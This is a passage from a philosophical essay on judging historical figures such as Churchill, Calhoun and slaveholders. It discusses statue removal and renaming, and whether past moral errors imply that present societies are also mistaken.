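The first step, from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, is that many ideals belong to particular roles, so an ideal teacher may be a terrible husband. The role also affects which wrongs matter. Tax evasion does not stop someone from being a heroic rescuer, but it would stop him from being an ideal campaigner for economic justice.

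The second step is relativist. Every society wants its teachers to educate their pupils, but a society that values discipline will fill in the rest of the ideal differently from one that values creativity. Archer and Matheson mean that the ideal teacher really is different in the two societies, not just that people's opinions about teachers differ. They do not say the same about right and wrong. If Churchill's orders helped to cause a famine, they were as wrong in 1943 as they would be now.

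The third step compares particular ideals, so two societies can disagree about almost everything else. Oddly, it implies that admiration for someone can stop being fitting over time. Archer and Matheson accept that it could have been fitting to admire Churchill in the 1980s even if it no longer is.

They reject the fourth step. They allow that the 1940s ideal may have tolerated indifference to the lives of colonial subjects, but they want historians to check this. Churchill's popularity is little evidence for it, they argue, because Hitler and Stalin were popular too. But they think such an ideal would be too far from any that people should hold today. They therefore think the different-time defence fails for Churchill, even in the version they have constructed, which they consider the best. They still count this version as progress, because both sides can now argue about whether his actions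 should stop people from admiring him without first settling whether morality is relative.

A deeper problem with the fourth step is that its two halves conflict. Churchill's defenders need to show that, by the standards of the 1940s, a British leader could let colonial subjects starve and still be a hero. But the stronger their case, the more the 1940s ideal of a hero differs from ours. If that ideal was close to ours, Churchill fell short of it, as Amery seems to have thought. The defenders' best reply is that both ideals include courage, judgement and refusing to surrender, and differ on only one point. Archer and Matheson would presumably answer that one difference is enough when more than a million lives depended on it.

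Archer and Matheson use Leonidas, the Spartan king who died fighting the Persians at Thermopylae in 480 BC, to test whether admiring someone from the past requires some overlap between past ideals and ours. An objector might say that we can admire his strength even though Spartan ideals of leadership have nothing in common with ours. Archer and Matheson reply that the ideals overlap somewhat, since people still want leaders to be strong, if more in mind and character than in body. They doubt that anyone could show Leonidas was admirable if there were no overlap.

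This saves the overlap condition but makes Churchill's case harder to judge. Sparta lived off the helots, whom it held in servitude and treated with great brutality, and a Spartan king's job included keeping them in servitude. If disregard for colonial subjects puts the 1940s ideal out of reach, the Spartan ideal of a leader should be out of reach too. Archer and Matheson could say that people admire Leonidas only as a brave soldier, but then Churchill's admirers could say that they admire him only for refusing to make peace in 1940. The judgement in each case depends largely on how narrowly people describe the ideal, and ideals relativism has no rule for how narrow the description should be.

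In *Judging the Past* (2023), Scarre argues that judgements of the dead can be fair and free of anachronism if they take account of the circumstances. This should apply to praise as much as to blame. Anyone who admires Leonidas is already morally judging a man who lived twenty-five centuries ago, and so cannot consistently object that the Spartans are too distant to be criticised for their treatment of the helots.

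The point about roles seems to me the most useful part of ideals relativism, and it weakens the case for honouring Caesar Rodney. Delaware honours him for a vote for liberty, which he cast while holding people in slavery. A slaveholder might still meet the ideal of a good surgeon or general, but it is much harder for him to meet the ideal of a champion of liberty, as British critics of the American colonists were already saying in the 1770s.

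### The duty to remove statues

In *The Duty to Remove Statues of Wrongdoers*, the philosopher Helen Frowe starts from what a state owes to the victims of wrongdoers. She argues that a public statue normally expresses esteem for the person it shows. If statues merely recorded who was important, she reasons, Britain would have one of Hitler. She also denies that statues honour only a particular achievement. A statue of the abolitionist William Wilberforce celebrates him as a person, unlike the Buxton Memorial Fountain in London, which celebrates the abolition of slavery. She would let an author who turned out to be a child abuser keep a book prize, but would take down the author's statue at the local library.

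Frowe argues that states have a duty to condemn serious violations of rights, such as killing, enslavement and rape. If a state took part in them or made them legal, it must also repudiate what it did. It owes this to the victims, because the wrongdoer treated them as though they did not count. A state cannot sincerely condemn a wrong while honouring the person who committed it.

This gives Frowe a strong reply to the objection that norms have shifted. A slaveholder who honestly believed that the people he held were better off enslaved may be less to blame than one who did not care, but slavery was just as degrading for those people, and they have the same claim to have it condemned. If the law helped make his belief respectable, the state must now repudiate that too. So Delaware could not defend a statue of Rodney by pointing out that it once allowed slavery.

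Frowe assumes for the sake of argument that Churchill was responsible for the Bengal famine and for violating the rights of people killed in the bombing of Dresden. Many people would weigh these wrongs against the defeat of the Nazis and decide to keep his statue. Frowe thinks this is the wrong comparison, because taking down the statue would not undo the victory. She compares what the state owes his victims with the good of having a statue, and she cannot see what that good is. Britain could show its gratitude with a memorial to winning the war.

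Other considerations can outweigh the duty to remove a statue. If removing it would start a riot in which innocent people got hurt, the state may have to leave it up. Frowe compares this to missing lunch with a friend in order to save a drowning child. It is right to miss the lunch, but the friend still deserves an explanation. In the same way, black Americans can reasonably resent a Confederate statue even if they agree that removing it would do more harm than good.

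Frowe accepts that many statues would have to go, perhaps most statues of historical figures. Some philosophers try to spare the very old ones. Johannes Schulz, for example, argues that Germans today have no reason to feel degraded by a statue of Julius Caesar, despite what he did to Germanic tribes. Frowe answers by imagining a genocide that leaves no survivors or descendants. If statues were objectionable only when they harmed living people, nobody would have a duty to remove a statue honouring the killers.

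That is a good argument against looking only at present harm, but it does not show that every statue of Caesar has to come down. Frowe allows museums to display statues of wrongdoers, because visitors understand that museums do not endorse everything they display. Bristol's statue of the slave trader Edward Colston, which protesters threw into the harbour in 2020, now lies on its back in a city museum, still covered in their paint. Most people probably see a statue of Caesar much as they would a museum exhibit, wherever it stands, whereas Churchill's statue in Parliament Square still honours him.

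### Monuments as family portraits

Demetriou (2022), in *Questioning the Assumptions of Moralism, Universalism, and Interpretive Dominance*, denies that monuments have to honour good people. He calls the view that they do "moralism" and contrasts it with "sentimentalism", the view that people put up monuments for roughly the reasons they hang family portraits: to remember, to mourn, to feel proud and to make a place feel like home. Someone may keep a picture of a grandfather who was good to the family without approving of a murder he committed.

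Demetriou's best example is Genghis Khan. In 2008 Mongolia finished a 250-ton steel statue of him on horseback, although his wars killed enormous numbers of people. Mongolians are proud of him because he was one of their own, and Demetriou doubts that many would want him to come back and fight such wars again.

Demetriou thinks this explains Frowe's evidence as well as her view does. Britain has no statue of Hitler because the British have no fond feelings for him. Nobody would put up a new statue of the imperialist Cecil Rhodes, but many people want to keep the old ones, just as people keep furniture they would not buy today. He also mentions the statues of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020. People put them up because his death moved them, not because they had examined his character.

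Demetriou is right that monuments serve many purposes besides marking someone as virtuous, and this partly answers Frowe's question about what good a statue does. People can be attached to a statue and may be hurt by losing it. But he concedes that how people use monuments does not settle how they should use them. Some monuments also include the moral praise that he says they don't need. The inscription on Colston's statue, for example, called him one of the "most virtuous and wise sons" of Bristol.

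The comparison with family portraits fails because other people have to use a public square. A family may hang the murderer's picture in its living room, but it would be cruel to hang it in a stairwell shared with the victim's children. Demetriou replies that a monument may belong to one part of a population. His example is the Castle of Good Hope in Cape Town, which has statues of four African leaders who were once imprisoned there. The four opposed the making of South Africa, and their peoples fought one another, yet he thinks that honouring them together helps to unite the country. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every monument must represent everybody. It is a weaker defence of the statue at the University of Cape Town that honoured Rhodes, who took land from the ancestors of some of the students there.

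In *Racist Monuments and the Tribal Right*, Timmerman answers Demetriou's earlier defence of such monuments. He finds Demetriou's tribalism objectionable, though he does not deny that human beings are a tribal species or that politics may have to make some allowance for this. As Demetriou describes it, Timmerman's own case against Confederate monuments is that they unavoidably harm black Americans, who have done nothing to deserve it. That objection applies whether or not monuments have to honour virtue. It is weaker against the statue of Genghis Khan, since few people near it think of themselves as his victims. As Frowe's imaginary genocide illustrates, this may be partly because he killed so many of the people he wronged.

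### Yale and John C. Calhoun

In 1931 Yale University named a residential college after John C. Calhoun, an 1804 graduate who became vice president and a senator and called slavery a "positive good". In April 2016 Yale's president, Peter Salovey, decided to keep the name, arguing that removing it would hide the history of slavery. After protests he appointed a committee, chaired by the law professor John Witt, to work out principles for such decisions.

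As Yale Alumni Magazine's *Calhoun decision will be revisited* reports, the committee started with a strong presumption against renaming, which Witt traced to "moral modesty". It then gave Yale four questions to ask:

1. Does one of the main things the person left behind conflict fundamentally with the university's mission?
2. Did people seriously dispute that part of his legacy where and when he lived?
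3. Did the university originally honour him for reasons that conflict with its mission?
4. Does the building do much to form a community among the people who use it?

According to the Yale Daily News, the committee expected that a name should usually go only if more than one answer counted against it.

The second question brings in the standards of the time, but it asks whether anyone seriously objected, whereas defenders of historical figures normally ask what most people accepted. If someone did object then, the objection is not just a modern prejudice. This suits Witt's modesty, because Yale does not have to rely only on its own values.

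Three advisers applied the principles to Calhoun and unanimously recommended a new name. In February 2017 Yale renamed the college after Grace Hopper, a pioneer of computer programming. Fortune's *Yale University to rename college tied to white supremacist and slavery defender* (2017) quotes Salovey's official reason, that Calhoun's legacy conflicted with Yale's mission and values. Wang and Svrluga's Washington Post report, *Yale renames Calhoun College because of historic ties to white supremacy, slavery*, also quotes evidence Salovey gave from Calhoun's own time. The scientist Benjamin Silliman, who also has a Yale college named after him, mourned Calhoun's death in 1850 but wrote that Calhoun had "in a great measure changed the state of opinion" about slavery in the South.

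Many slaveholders of Jefferson's generation had admitted that slavery was an evil, and Calhoun helped to persuade their grandchildren that it was a good. The New York Review of Books reports that Yale's review found him to be more than a man of his time. Archer and Matheson's point about Churchill applies even more strongly to Calhoun, because he worked hard to spread the opinions that might otherwise excuse him.

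Yale's second question has a serious flaw as a general test, though. It counts a lack of opposition to a wrong towards keeping the name, so it would protect the heroes of a society that silenced its critics more than those of a society that let them speak. The question also does not say whose objections count. If enslaved people's objections count, slavery was contested wherever it existed, and every slaveholder fails the test. Excluding their objections would leave out the people who knew most about slavery. The committee limited these problems by making this only one of four questions.

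The first question has drawn more criticism. In a survey of alumni for Yale Daily News' *What's in a name?* (2017), 61 percent of 1,816 respondents approved of the new name. Some opponents feared that it would lead to further renamings, and 28 responses mentioned that Elihu Yale himself had taken part in the slave trade. One graduate worried instead that a cynic might think the committee had written the principles to remove Calhoun's name and no one else's. Samuel Morse, for example, was hostile to Catholics, but people remember him for the telegraph, so his college will probably keep its name. By the same reasoning, Rodney would probably keep his statue, because people remember him for his vote. Frowe would disagree, because she thinks it is wrong to honour people who committed serious wrongs, even when the honour is for something else. Yale's question is more useful for working out what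 an honour celebrates than what the victims of the person honoured deserve.

In *Politics by another name*, Kronman (2019) regards Yale's renaming of Calhoun College as a political event and a sign of the creeping politicisation of universities. Protests certainly helped lead Yale to reconsider the name, but its reasons for changing it could still be good ones. Yale also did not try to remove every trace of Calhoun. According to the Yale Daily News, it left his name carved over the college gate and his statue on a tower, and planned to explain them.

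### Names and statues restored in 2025

Jonathan Holloway, the dean of Yale College, had raised his family in Calhoun College. He told the Yale Daily News that he detested Calhoun but was partly sad to lose the name, which to him meant a community. The American government found a way to satisfy similar feelings about Fort Bragg in North Carolina, which had become Fort Liberty after Congress made the army drop names that honoured Confederates. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, restored the old name, but in honour of Roland Bragg, a private who won the Silver Star in the Second World War. The government could therefore bring back the name without officially having to defend the Confederate general Braxton Bragg as a man of his time.

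A month later, President Trump's order on American history came closer to the different-time defence. It forbids monuments to disparage Americans, "including persons living in colonial times". The order gives no reason for mentioning them, but presumably the thought is that critics judge them too harshly by modern standards. Trump also told the Interior Department to look into restoring monuments that had come down since the start of 2020.

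That October the National Park Service put back a statue in Washington of Albert Pike, a Confederate general and leading Freemason. Protesters had pulled it down in 2020. The Park Service cited historic preservation law and Trump's orders, and said that the statue honours Pike's work for Freemasonry. That last point appeals to his main legacy, much like the argument that would protect Morse at Yale, and Frowe would reject it for the same reason. An appeal to the standards of the time would not have helped much either, because Union veterans objected to the statue before it went up in 1901, even though the Freemasons had agreed to show Pike in civilian clothes.

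## What past moral errors imply about our own views

The people who took down these names and statues have customs of their own, and later generations may think as badly of some of them as we do of slavery. People draw three quite different conclusions from this thought:

- We are probably wrong about something serious.
- We should be less sure of some particular belief, such as the belief that everyone deserves equal consideration.
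- There is no moral truth for anyone to be right or wrong about.

Past moral errors give us reason to expect that some of our own moral views are mistaken, but doubting a particular view, or concluding that there is no moral truth, requires a separate argument. Similarly, someone who learns that every earlier edition of an atlas contained mistakes should expect mistakes in the new one. But that is a poor reason to doubt that Paris is in France, and no reason to think that cities have no location. To doubt the entry for Paris, she would need evidence about that entry, such as that the mapmaker copied it from a bad source. A person who concludes from past moral errors that there is no moral truth also loses the evidence he started from, because he can no longer say that the slaveholders were mistaken and the abolitionists right.

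### A moral catastrophe that nobody has noticed

The American philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that liberal Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as a serious, large-scale wrong for which many members of the society share responsibility. His view differs from Bernard Williams's because he assumes that people can be wrong about morality however sincere they are.

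Evan Williams argues by induction that we probably have horrific moral blind spots. Nearly every society has had them, though its members usually felt good about their values, and we are in much the same position. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on having given up human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams adds that his parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, which suggests that his is not that generation.

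The strength of this argument depends on how similar we are to earlier societies. People today can read about past mistakes, and far more of them are free to complain. That should make a grave mistake less likely, but Americans in 1950 had many of these advantages and still had segregation.

His other argument, which he calls disjunctive, would apply even to a reader whose political causes had all succeeded. A society can go badly wrong in so many ways that it would be surprising if it avoided them all. He looks for possible wrongs that would victimise about a million people a year, or be comparably bad. For example, Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human being, and the wrongness of killing depends on consciousness, the slaughter alone is a catastrophe. If the US imprisoned people at the rate of Britain, Canada or Mexico, at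 least one and a half million of its prisoners would be free.

A society can also err either by permitting a practice that is wrong or by condemning one that is not. If opponents of abortion are right about fetuses, the US has permitted about a million killings a year for decades. If they are wrong, many women have given up careers and marriages to continue accidental pregnancies because their culture wrongly taught them that they should.

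### Ten practices with a 5% risk each

Small doubts about individual practices can add up to a large doubt that all of them are acceptable. Suppose someone thinks that each of ten common practices has a 5% chance of being a grave wrong. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten are acceptable is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one is a grave wrong. Evan Williams uses fifteen practices, which lowers the chance that all are acceptable to 46%.

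The result depends on the risks being independent, but whether several practices are wrong may depend on the same moral question. If animals' suffering matters much more than people think, then factory farming, industrial fishing and many animal experiments may all be wrong. The table keeps the risk for each practice at 5% and changes only how the risks are related.

| How the ten risks are related | Chance that at least one practice is a grave wrong | Average number of grave wrongs, if there are any |
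|---|---|---|
| At most one of the ten can be wrong | 50% | 1 |
| Independent | 40% | 1.2 |
| There is a one-in-ten chance that a shared bias has misled us, in which case each practice has an even chance of being wrong. Otherwise all are acceptable. | 10% | 5 |
| All ten are wrong or none is | 5% | 10 |

The expected number of wrongs is one half in every row. When the risks rise and fall together, we are more likely to have made no grave mistake, but if we have made one, we have probably made several.

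Evan Williams discusses only the kind of dependence between risks that helps his argument. He points out that some possible wrongs exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently, and that this raises the total risk. But shared causes of error lower it. He could answer, probably correctly, that a full list would have many more than fifteen items and that some of the risks are well above 5%. Still, his argument needs many separate moral questions, and a long list of practices may contain fewer of these than it seems to.

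The 5% risk is also invented. If each of ten independent practices had a 1% risk of being gravely wrong, the chance that at least one was would be about 10%. With a 10% risk, it would be about 65%. The 40% is therefore not a measurement. The calculation shows only that a person can be confident about each practice and still have good reason to doubt that all of them are acceptable. It gives no reason to be less confident about any one of them, since each still has a 95% chance of being acceptable.

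That makes it hard to know what to do. Someone who is unsure about eating animals can stop eating them, but Evan Williams points out that many questions have no such safe option. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, and money spent on protecting the environment cannot also feed the hungry. He recommends instead that societies try to learn faster and keep their decisions easy to reverse. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which, if enough states had ratified it, would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong about slavery.

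The advice about reversible decisions is sensible. He also suggests considering sacrifices as large as those of a war to speed up intellectual progress, including less medical care for the elderly and dying. He admits that later generations might have to reverse such measures. This seems a strong reason not to adopt them, since neglecting dying people for the sake of progress is the sort of thing our descendants would condemn.

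### The liberal who learns that liberalism is recent

A woman who believes in equal rights may feel less sure of them when she learns how few people in history have agreed with her. If she had been born in 1500, she would probably have thought that God or nature had put some people above others. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, Bernard Williams (2000) argues that this unease rests on an illusion.

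He calls the history of an outlook "vindicatory" if it explains the change from the earlier outlook in a way that gives both sides reason to see the change as an improvement. The history of science is often vindicatory, since a new theory typically explains why the old one had seemed right. He doubts that the history of liberalism is. Defenders of the old order of kings and hereditary ranks could have lost an argument to the early liberals only if both sides shared some aim that liberal ideas served better. But people's ideas of freedom and reason were changing at the same time. The liberals won mostly because people lost confidence in the old order, and not necessarily because the liberals had the better argument.

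The liberal is disappointed because she wanted a vindicatory history. Bernard Williams asks why she should want one. Her disappointment that her outlook is a product of history depends on imagining herself as a free intelligence who could have chosen among all possible outlooks. But she is a product of the same history, so there was never an earlier, neutral version of her on whom liberalism was imposed. Williams says her belief that everyone deserves equal consideration is "simply there", with nothing more basic to justify it, and she can go on arguing from it while knowing where it came from. He also rejects the American philosopher Richard Rorty's suggestion that liberals should act on their beliefs while regarding them with irony, because he doubts that anyone can keep the two attitudes apart.

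This may relieve the liberal's unease, but it would have relieved a slaveholder's too. A Virginian planter could have said that history had made both him and his belief in white superiority, and that to him the belief was simply there. Bernard Williams thought some histories discredit a belief more than others. In discussing hierarchical societies, he asked whether people accepted a belief only because of the power it was meant to justify. The planter's belief fails that test badly, since slaveholders' laws and customs helped sustain it. So learning that a belief spread because it suited powerful people should make anyone less confident in it, though learning that it is recent should not by itself do so.

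He also seems too pessimistic about particular reforms. The Germantown Quakers argued against slavery from the golden rule, which Christian slaveholders also professed. John Newton, an English clergyman who had captained slave ships in the 1750s, published a pamphlet against the trade in 1788. A few converts do not prove the reformers right, and many white Southerners later became more convinced that slavery was good. But Newton could give reasons for changing his mind that his younger self would have understood, which is roughly what a vindicatory history requires.

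### When disagreement with the dead counts against us

If most living doctors rejected a treatment, a patient who believed in it ought to worry. Most people who have ever lived would have rejected equality between men and women, but their number gives us a similar reason to worry about our belief in it only if they reached their opinions to some extent independently. A thousand villagers who repeat what one priest taught them, for example, add little to the priest's own testimony.

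Some of our moral disagreement with people of the past is also shallower than it looks. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) lists three ways philosophers try to explain moral disagreement away. The same principle may have different results in different circumstances, so foragers who left a dying man behind when food ran out may have valued his life as much as we would. People may also disagree about nonmoral facts. An inquisitor, for example, may have believed that heretics would drag other souls to hell. Or one side may be repeating the biases of its culture.

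People accepted slavery partly because many believed false things about those they enslaved, many thought no society could do without slaves, and slaveholders had an obvious interest in believing it was acceptable. Given these influences, their disagreement with us gives us very little reason to doubt that slavery was wrong.

Past people's disagreement with us should count for more when they had thought about the question, knew it from experience and gained nothing from their answer. In imperial China, for example, people held that adult children owed their aged parents a home and constant care, and many provided this despite great hardship. Someone who rarely visits his mother in a nursing home cannot dismiss their opinion as self-serving. He can point out that daughters-in-law did much of the work and had little say, and that fewer people then lived long enough to need years of nursing.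 These are good points, but they do not fully explain the disagreement, and he should probably be a little less comfortable with his own conduct.

### Whether moral change is learning or drift

Past moral errors alone do not show that nobody has moral knowledge. Sceptics commonly argue that genes, emotions and culture produce our moral beliefs, and that none of these is a reliable guide to moral truth, even if there is any. The American philosopher Michael Huemer is a moral realist, meaning that he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that the sceptics' account cannot explain the direction in which moral beliefs have moved.

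He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad commitment to treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence. He argues that societies worldwide have been moving towards it for centuries. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has outlawed slavery. Women have gained the vote almost everywhere, and democracy had spread to about half the world's countries when he wrote. Genes cannot explain this trend, since racism declined in the 1960s without racists suddenly having fewer children. The trend does not look like random cultural drift either, since attitudes to war, torture, slavery and women all moved in the same direction. He concludes that people have gradually been discovering that liberalism is true.

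In Huemer's account of moral progress, few people can see far beyond the norms of their own society, but some can always see a little further than the rest. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that the state should tolerate other religions, but not atheists. Once people had accepted this, later reformers could more easily extend toleration to atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are less biased than their opponents and often hold influential positions, for example as writers or professors.

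Slavery doesn't fit this last part well. Jefferson was as influential as anyone and did very little against it, while people with no position ran away, petitioned and rebelled. Hopster similarly objects that groups demanding their due, rather than experts with unusual insight, typically drove moral change.

He also doubts that the trends are separate pieces of evidence. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's arguments, and countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after a war that had affected most of them. Growing wealth and trade may have pushed many societies in the same direction. On one historical account he cites, abolitionists succeeded only when wage labour offered a workable alternative to slavery, although people had long recognised that slavery was morally doubtful. He also points to reversals such as Nazi Germany. A realist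 can say that the Nazis were extremely biased, but this explains little about why they came to power when they did.

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, offers a different explanation for the spread of liberal values. Most people dislike being bullied, and they demand better treatment whenever they are strong enough to get it. Early hunter-gatherers overthrew their dominant males and set up fairly equal societies. Farming brought rulers with armies, who were much harder to overthrow, so the return to equality has been slow. As life becomes safer, people also feel more empathy for strangers. He argues that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth, so the spread of liberal values is not evidence for or against moral realism.

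These criticisms seriously weaken the inference that because many societies came to agree, they discovered an independent truth, but they do not show that the change was mere drift. Hopster himself gives a large role to consistency. A man who condemns dogfighting but eats factory-farmed meat may have to change his mind when a friend asks what the difference is. He then learns something about what his own principles imply, whether or not those principles are true independently of what anyone thinks. Cofnas is right that enslaved people had an interest in opposing slavery, but they were also the best witnesses to what it was like. People who finally listened to them learned facts that bore directly on whether slavery was wrong.

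*Does Philosophy Have a Vindicatory History?* (Queloz 2017) distinguishes histories of discovery, of progress and of change. The distinction is useful here because a change can be an improvement without being a discovery like that of a new planet. A person can be confident that abolition was progress of this kind without taking a side on moral realism.

Huemer also shows why the belief that slavery is wrong can be justified even though we got it from our culture. Most people who know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old could not explain how its age was worked out. They trust their society's experts, and doing so in most earlier societies would have given them a false answer. They still know the Earth's age, because scientists reached it by a reliable method. He thinks the same can be true of moral beliefs. Even if he is too optimistic about the method behind moral beliefs, the comparison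 shows that "you would have thought otherwise in 1500" is not enough to discredit a belief. He also expects further moral progress, so he accepts that we are still wrong about some things, but he insists that we know slavery is wrong.

### Appiah's signs of future condemnation

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, suggests three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. People have already heard the arguments against it. Its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity rather than offer a moral argument. And its supporters avoid facts that might trouble them, as many people who ate sugar avoided thinking about the slaves who grew it. GOOD's *What's the Present-Day Equivalent of Slavery?* discusses his article, whose four candidates were prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of the elderly and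 the treatment of the environment.

Appiah took the signs from practices that people had already come to condemn, so naturally they fit those practices. A fairer test is whether they would have worked at the time. He admits that it can be hard to tell a movement like abolition from one like Prohibition while it is happening. The signs fit drinking in 1910 quite well. Americans had heard the case against alcohol for decades. Many drinkers replied that people had always drunk and always would, and few wanted to hear about husbands who beat their wives when drunk. Someone using the signs would have expected later generations to condemn drinking, but the country repealed Prohibition in 1933, and most people today see nothing wrong with a glass of wine.

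The signs also fit American slavery less well than expected. By the 1830s Calhoun and others were defending it with moral arguments, so by the second sign it would have looked safer from future condemnation in 1850 than in 1790, even though it was abolished in 1865. The first sign cannot identify a wrong that nobody has yet criticised, as was once the case with much of what people now call sexual harassment.

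People can also apply the signs to suit themselves. *What's Headed to History's Dustbin*, a reply in the Catholic publication Crisis Magazine, objects that abortion fits the signs perfectly but is missing from Appiah's list. That goes too far, because defenders of abortion do offer moral arguments, especially about a woman's right to control her own body. But applying the second sign is hard without first deciding which arguments deserve to count as moral, and people on each side will tend to count their own.

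Even a perfect forecast of future moral views would not show that a practice is wrong, since future people can make mistakes too. Econlib (2013) accepts this but argues that imagining their verdict is still useful, because people find it easy to support whatever everyone around them supports. For slaveholders, it says, knowing that slavery would become unpopular would have been "Drano [drain cleaner] for clogged minds". Appiah's second and third signs are similarly useful. If a man notices that his only defence of factory farming is that people have always eaten meat, and that he changes the channel when a slaughterhouse appears, he has learned something about his reasons, regardless of what future generations think.

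### Whether excusing our ancestors means excusing ourselves

People sometimes say that anyone who excuses past slaveholders must also excuse people today. If nobody could reasonably expect a man in 1700 to see what was wrong with his society's customs, then nobody can expect it of us. Some people find this conclusion comforting, and others take it as a reason not to excuse the slaveholders.

Consistency requires us to apply the same test to past people and to ourselves, but the results may differ. One difference is that we know how often whole societies have been wrong. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, explains why this might matter. On his account, people who have thought about a moral question and know that they do not know the answer take a chance when they act, while people who have never thought about it, or have reached a false answer, do not.

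Guerrero's example is Douglas, who wants to kill a pig for dinner. Douglas has tried hard to work out whether a pig's life matters enough to make this wrong, and he cannot decide. He has plenty of other food he would enjoy, but he kills the pig anyway because he likes the taste. Guerrero thinks that if killing the pig is wrong, Douglas is to blame for it, even though he is not to blame for his ignorance. If Guerrero is right, Rosen's regress fails at its first step. The principle behind the example is that someone who knows she does not know whether a living thing has significant moral status should not kill it, unless she believes something of real moral weight compels her to. Guerrero suggests similar rules about injuring, shooting and invading.

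The principle can seem too strict. A nervous person might be unsure whether trees or even bacteria matter morally, and could hardly live without harming them. As one remedy, Guerrero considers applying the principle only when someone is, say, less than 80% confident that a thing doesn't matter morally. He also points out that people often have weighty reasons to act. He thinks most women who have abortions have such reasons, but he doubts that the taste of pork is one.

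With the 80% threshold, Guerrero's principle leads to an odd result in the example of the ten practices. A person who is 95% confident about each practice satisfies it every time, yet has a 40% chance of taking part in a grave wrong. So knowing that we are probably wrong about something does not put us in Douglas's position towards everything we do, because he had a specific doubt about a specific pig. General knowledge of human error gives us a reason to look for specific doubts, and the principle applies once we find one.

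Guerrero also argues that the duty to investigate grows with what is at stake. Someone counting a town's residents may knock at an abandoned house, call out and move on, but someone about to demolish the house has to search every room. He thinks this makes even the ancient slaveholder blameworthy, because a man who beats and sells people ought to ask whether it is wrong. This seems harsh on Rosen's Hittite lord if he had never heard anyone question slavery. It is much less harsh on people who have read about the Hittites, the Romans and the American South, since they can hardly say it never occurred to them that a respectable custom might be terrible.

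In some ways we may still have a better excuse than our ancestors. Guerrero imagines a president who consults every relevant expert before signing a law but turns out to be wrong for reasons nobody could have foreseen. He does not blame her, and someone today who had investigated a practice as carefully would have a similar defence. Some possible wrongs are also very hard to think of. Evan Williams mentions the possibility that each human brain contains a second, subordinate consciousness whose misery we have never noticed. He says our failure to notice would perhaps be a partial excuse. Most people would think it a very good one, and much better than any excuse for ignoring the suffering of pigs, which critics have described in detail for decades.

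The appeal to symmetry also has a practical problem. We excuse people for what they have already done, so someone who is still deciding what to do cannot settle the matter by predicting that historians will be lenient. If he is preparing that excuse in advance, he evidently suspects that what he is considering is wrong.

Some people in the past were in Douglas's position, perhaps including the Quakers who found the Germantown protest too weighty to decide. If they did not know whether slavery was wrong, they had no good reason to let their members go on buying people while they made up their minds.
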